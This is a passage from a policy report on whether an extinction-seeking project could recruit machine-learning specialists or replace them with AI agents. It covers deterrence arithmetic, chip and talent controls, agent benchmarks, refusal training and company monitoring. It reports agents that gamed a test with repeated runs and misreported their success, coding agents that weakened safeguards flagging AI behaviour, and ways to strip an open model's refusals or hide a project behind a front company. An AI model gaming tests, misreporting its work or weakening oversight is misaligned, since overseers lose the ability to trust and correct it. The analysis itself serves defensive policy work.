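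A project could also hire machine-learning researchers through consulting firms. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) used LinkedIn profiles to look for such researchers among the 3.27 million employees of 403 consulting firms. It estimated that about 1,121 had strong research skills, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The range is wide partly because even a small error rate can greatly change the count when a method screens millions of people.

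The team then gave eight firms a three-day trial. Each had to extend a method for making a model forget selected material and fit it into existing software. Three firms scored above 90%, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Prices ranged from free to $350 an hour. But even highly competent firms preferred the client to provide someone to set the research direction, so a leader without technical training would probably need at least one specialist who understood the aim.

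### The recruitment arithmetic

The number of recruits available to a project is roughly

R = N × s × (1 − d)

N is the number of people with the right skills, s is the share of them who would join if they faced no threat, and d is the share of those willing whom threats deter. Nobody has measured s for a project openly aimed at human extinction. The 1% used below is an assumption and may be much too high.

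The last three columns of the table show roughly what share of the willing specialists would have to be deterred by threats to leave a project short of staff. A team of 170 is close to the length of the Chinese author lists, 30 is about the size of Arcee, and five is a plausible number for altering an open-weight model.

| Pool | Share willing | Willing people | Team of 170 | Team of 30 | Team of 5 |
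|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | Already short | 40% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | Already short | Already short | One of the five |
| 70,000 | 1% | 700 | 76% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 70,000 | 0.1% | 70 | Already short | 57% | 93% |
| 70,000 | 0.01% | 7 | Already short | Already short | 29% |

If 1% of the staff at top companies were willing, a project could find 50 people, which is too few for a team of 170 even without deterrence. The same share of conference attendees would supply 700, and threats would have to deter about 76% of them to prevent a team of that size. To stop a team of five from forming among the 50 company staff, threats would have to deter more than 90% of them.

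The number of potential recruits depends as much on willingness as on deterrence. A drop in the share of specialists willing to join from one in a hundred to one in a thousand shrinks the pool as much as a threat that deters 90% of them. A profession's strong rejection of human extinction may therefore protect against such a project more than any plausible prison sentence would.

For small teams, the averages in the table overstate how well deterrence works. In the last row, deterring 29% of seven willing people leaves an average of five. But the actual number varies, and if people decide independently, there is about a 56% chance that five or more remain. To reduce that chance to 5%, threats would have to deter about 72%.

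The arithmetic also treats all willing people as equally easy to deter. Suppose the 700 consist of 630 hired experts and 70 believers whom no threat can influence. Deterring every hired expert would leave a project that needed 170 people 100 short, but one that needed five would still have 70 candidates. This is the main reason deterring specialists works better against large projects than small ones.

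However, a leader cannot contact everyone who might be willing. He can't advertise the job honestly, and any stranger he approaches might report him to the police. If he can safely reach only one in ten of the 700, he has 70 candidates before any are deterred. His recruits also need complementary skills, since five people who can all prepare data may not include anyone who can keep a cluster running.

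He could attract more people by hiding the aim. Schons and colleagues contacted 97 firms about legitimate AI safety work, and 20 applied. If a front company offering ordinary contracts did as well, about 21% of those it approached would be interested, far more than the 1% assumed for people who know the aim. Threats would do little to reduce that share, because the applicants would see nothing wrong with the work.

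### The numbers for each route

Training a leading model may depend on a few experienced people even if the full team is large. If each of Luan's 150 had a 1% chance of being willing, there would be 1.5 willing people on average, with a 78% chance of at least one but only about a 2% chance of five or more. A project that needed five would probably fail even without threats. If it needed only one to supervise less experienced engineers, deterring half of the willing people would cut its chance of finding that person from 78% to 53%.

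Many more people could learn to alter an open-weight model. If 10 million people know enough to learn the work and one in 100,000 would join, there would be 100 candidates, and threats would have to deter at least 96 of them to prevent a team of five. Most would be less skilled than the s1 team, and a leader would have trouble finding them, but with that many candidates, a shortage of talent would offer little protection.

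Directing existing AI agents may take only one person. If the leader can do it, the project doesn't need to recruit any specialists, so threatening them would not stop it.

### What makes a specialist hard to replace

Large training runs require tacit knowledge because so much goes wrong. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. An engineer who has dealt with hundreds of such failures can recognise problems that would take a newcomer days to diagnose, and few people outside large companies have had the chance to learn this skill.

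Even so, a well-staffed company can survive the loss of experienced people. The *DeepSeek-V4* report marks at least six people who also worked on DeepSeek-V3 as having left, yet the company reported on a new version three months later. It still had many employees who knew the work, and it could recruit openly. A secret project with only one experienced engineer would be much more vulnerable to losing her.

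Companies can also train newcomers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) points out that DeepSeek built a leading laboratory with Chinese researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. It also describes how a few talented researchers set the pace of progress in early computer weather forecasting. One of them, Carl-Gustaf Rossby, moved from the United States to Sweden in 1947, and seven years later Sweden became the first country to issue regular computer forecasts. A single expert can therefore matter a lot in a young field, but less once he has taught others.

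When methods are published, newcomers can copy them instead of working them out, which makes specialists easier to replace. Published advances also let less capable teams do more with the hardware they already have. Barnett and Scher observe that companies increasingly keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. If this continues for years, outsiders could fall further behind the best developers, and the people who know the secret methods would become harder to replace.

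Remote work widens the pool of specialists, because a project can hire people who would never move to its base. It also complicates prosecution. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft treaty would make all three governments responsible for stopping their part of any banned research. Without such an agreement, each government might assume that another was responsible for the case.

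High pay elsewhere makes experienced people harder to recruit now. But it also encourages more students to enter the field, which may make specialists easier to replace later.

### Talent and chips as points of control

Most proposals for controlling AI development focus on chips and the security of model weights. Barnett and Scher consider human expertise also critical as a point of control, and neglected by policymakers. They suggest steering key researchers towards safer work, changing immigration law to attract experts to cooperating countries, and looking for ways to check what experts are doing without invading their privacy. They also warn that AI may eventually make human experts largely obsolete.

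Chips are easier to control than specialists in several ways. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them. A government can count chips, seize them and restrict sales without guessing anyone's motives. Chips also can't multiply the way knowledge does when one engineer teaches another.

But small numbers of chips are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Arcee's 2,048 chips, which were newer and more powerful than H100s, would fall in the uncertain range. The draft treaty would require monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, so the s1 team's hardware would have been just small enough to be exempt.

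People are harder to count than chips, but they can report a project to the police. Scher and colleagues believe top researchers are few enough that governments could track a significant share of them. This might work for a few hundred people, but tracking everyone who could fine-tune a model would mean monitoring millions.

Skill and hardware can also partly replace each other. Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* suggests that even xAI may get less than 10% of its chips' theoretical output during training. The earlier estimate that 2,000 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a little over three weeks assumed the chips would reach about 50%. At 10%, the same run would take almost four months, giving the company renting out the chips much longer to notice something odd. A project that lost its best cluster engineer might still finish, but it would have to use more chips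 or stay hidden for longer.

Controls on talent and chips reinforce each other against a project that is training a large model. Neither offers much protection against a team of five that has already downloaded a capable model, so the decision to release that model's weights may matter more than any later attempt to deter the people who modify it.

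## AI models as substitutes for recruited specialists

A project that can use AI agents for technical work needs to recruit fewer specialists, which leaves a government fewer people to deter. The leading AI companies provide the best evidence of how far agents can already substitute for specialists, because they have the strongest agents and are trying to automate their own research.

### What agents do at AI companies

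OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. The estimates cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

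Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A project training a large model needs someone to watch the run day and night, and agents could take over much of that work.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better choices could explain some of the improvement. These researchers can also describe a task precisely and recognise a bad answer. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting at the company, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. A leader with no technical training would probably get much less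 out of the same agents.

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Taken literally, this means three engineers with agents are worth at least as much as five without them.

A project that needs fewer people is also less likely to be reported while recruiting them. In the earlier example, a project that needed five engineers had a 60% chance of being reported if only one in ten of the people it asked said yes. If it needed only three, it could expect 27 refusals instead of 45, and the chance would fall to about 42%. But the survey question was hypothetical, and the respondents had OpenAI's models, chips and colleagues to work with.

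In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is less than half of the company's average stock-based pay in 2025. A project could buy this labour without persuading anyone to join, as long as the seller did not notice what the work was for.

Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had its own model, Claude, rate how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

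A company's ratings of its own product need an outside check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

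### Where agents still need a researcher

Most of these figures are for tasks that a person had already defined. An apocalyptic project would also need someone to decide what to try and to recognise when an approach was not working.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

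The agents handled the engineering by themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, but otherwise helped only with things like passwords and deadlines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

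The agents' research was poor, and the study's researchers rated the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

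Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge not knowing how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. A project that aimed only to improve a known score might not need the judgement these agents lacked.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a model. The task had a clear score, and each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention, which neither agent had seen, that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's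 method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised the problem. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, so agents do not always mislead their users, but a leader who could not check the work could not tell when they did. Asahara had a similar problem with Endo, who kept the biological programme running through years of failure.

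Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper in a separate test, but none of them matched the original result. Published methods, like the Russian papers on sarin that Aum may have had, still leave a good deal for a skilled person to work out.

These results may soon be out of date. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. However, Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An apocalyptic project might accept a lower standard,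 but it would still need the system to work.

The evidence suggests that agents can partly replace people in all five of the jobs described at the start, though to very different degrees.

| Job | What agents have done | What probably still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training design | Ran hundreds of experiments, but found no method close to the human one | Choosing ideas and knowing when to drop them |
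| Cluster engineering | Succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks; repaired crashing machines | Unfamiliar failures across thousands of chips |
| Data preparation | Built their own datasets, which experts found small and poorly justified | Deciding whether the data suit the purpose |
| Model alteration | Fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters | Checking that the altered model does what the agent reports |
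| Agent integration | Succeeded at 25% of tasks writing code to run models | Much of the harder software |

A project could therefore do without some of its junior engineers sooner than it could do without its best researcher. That would leave it more dependent on one or two people. A government could still deter them if they were hired experts, but it might have nobody left to deter if the best researcher was a believer or the leader himself.

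### Whether AI can turn a novice into a specialist

AI could also help a project by making its existing members more skilled. Aum and al-Qaeda ended up relying on trusted men with limited skills for their biological weapons. If AI could make up for that lack of skill, a leader could choose recruits for devotion without losing much ability, and threats that deter hired experts would matter less.

The best test so far comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Those without AI could use the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

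So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and companies have released several generations since. It also tested manual work, where a model can only give advice. An AI agent can fine-tune a model on request, so the trial may understate how much AI would help someone with no experience of machine learning. The trial is more informative about a project that wanted AI to help its members make a pathogen, because they would still have to learn the laboratory work.

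### Refusal by people and by models

Someone who works for a project can refuse an order, leave or go to the police. If 30 people know a project's aim and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 79%. With three people, it is about 14%. Replacing staff with AI agents therefore makes it less likely that an insider will report the project, even if the agents do the work no better.

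The need to recruit people has always been an imperfect check on such projects. No Aum scientist is known to have resigned over the weapons, and believers who live and work together are unlikely to make that decision independently. But the Tinner family worked with American officials while supplying Libya, and a microbiologist in Indonesia turned Sufaat down. If AI agents replaced specialists, governments would lose the benefit of such refusals and betrayals unless developers trained their models to refuse as well.

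*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It forbids Claude from ever assisting an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity, however persuasive the argument for doing so. This rule would cover the central aim of an apocalyptic project.

The document also discusses illegitimate seizures of power, which in the past needed "many hands", such as soldiers, officials and employees, and could fail if enough of them refused. Askell and colleagues worry that AI could make those people unnecessary, so they want Claude to refuse as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The blog Open Thinkering compares Claude's role to that of a conscientious objector.

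In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) similarly argue that a leader who wants to overthrow a government has usually needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. They are particularly concerned about systems loyal to one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful models. They want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups, test models for hidden loyalties and share access to powerful systems more widely.

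This argument applies most directly to an apocalyptic leader inside an AI company or government, who could try to have a model trained without the usual limits. The staff who train and test the model would then be in the best position to stop him, and whistleblower protections would matter a great deal. A small group outside such an organisation would have to rely on a model that someone else had trained.

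Copies of one model are also likely to respond to the same request in much the same way, whereas the consciences and fears of a hundred engineers will vary, and a leader cannot be sure that none will object. Training the model to refuse can therefore deny a project a whole workforce of copies at once, but if the training fails in some situation, it may fail in every copy.

A model that refuses to help a project will not necessarily report it. Askell and colleagues want Claude, for now, to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. Ruling out such reports protects innocent users from false accusations, but it leaves detection to the company running the model. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to object by openly declining to take part, so a project should not expect it to alter its work secretly,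 as Swiss prosecutors said the Tinners had done.

The document describes what Anthropic intends, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave accordingly. It also does not fully fit some specialised Claude models. Like an unwitting human helper, even a well-trained model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. Improving an agent's long-term planning is a normal commercial request, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Anthropic regards excessive caution as harmful too, so it cannot simply train Claude to refuse at the slightest doubt.

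### Models on a company's servers and models a project controls

A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations as well as relying on the model to refuse requests. It might then detect a plan that the model failed to recognise from a single request.

The volume of activity makes monitoring difficult. According to IT之家, Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by agents on its own systems in August 2026, and its automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for closer examination but passed only the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers. Monitoring on this scale therefore depends heavily on software to decide what people see. These figures concern agents working inside Anthropic and do not measure how well any company would detect an apocalyptic project among its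 customers.

Software that monitors AI models can fail too. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards that were supposed to flag problematic behaviour by AI. If companies let agents maintain the systems that detect misuse, people need to check those systems independently.

Developers cannot monitor how a project uses an open-weight model on its own machines. The project can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and an apocalyptic leader would have no reason to keep the refusals.

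In early December 2026 the best open-weight models, which came from Chinese companies, were some months behind the leading closed ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which tests whether software maintainers would accept a model's changes, found that open models had considerable room for improvement, especially those from Western developers. The highest score was 45.5%, from the closed model Claude Opus 5.5, so even the leading systems often produced work that maintainers would not accept.

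A lag of a few months in open-weight models can make a large difference to what a project's agents can do. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If open-weight models followed the same path seven months later, a project that downloaded one in October 2026 would have agents that completed about 23% of such tasks, and it would have to wait until May 2027 for 46%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's figures also depend on its staff and internal software. The lag gives governments and developers time to prepare, but a patient leader can wait for better open-weight models.

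Progress may also become harder to follow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give this warning about models' ability to do AI research. If evaluators cannot tell what a model can do before its developer releases the weights, they may discover a dangerous ability when it is too late to withdraw the model.

A developer can make an open-weight model less useful to criminals by leaving dangerous material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, and by 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models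 on one independent index.

Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. This is probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which the developer wanted to keep. Removing material might work better for abilities that depend on rarer knowledge, such as some work with pathogens, but the Kimi result does not test this.

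Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a project cannot recover missing knowledge just by making the model more willing to help. Somebody has to supply it, which may mean recruiting a specialist whom the threat of prison could still deter.
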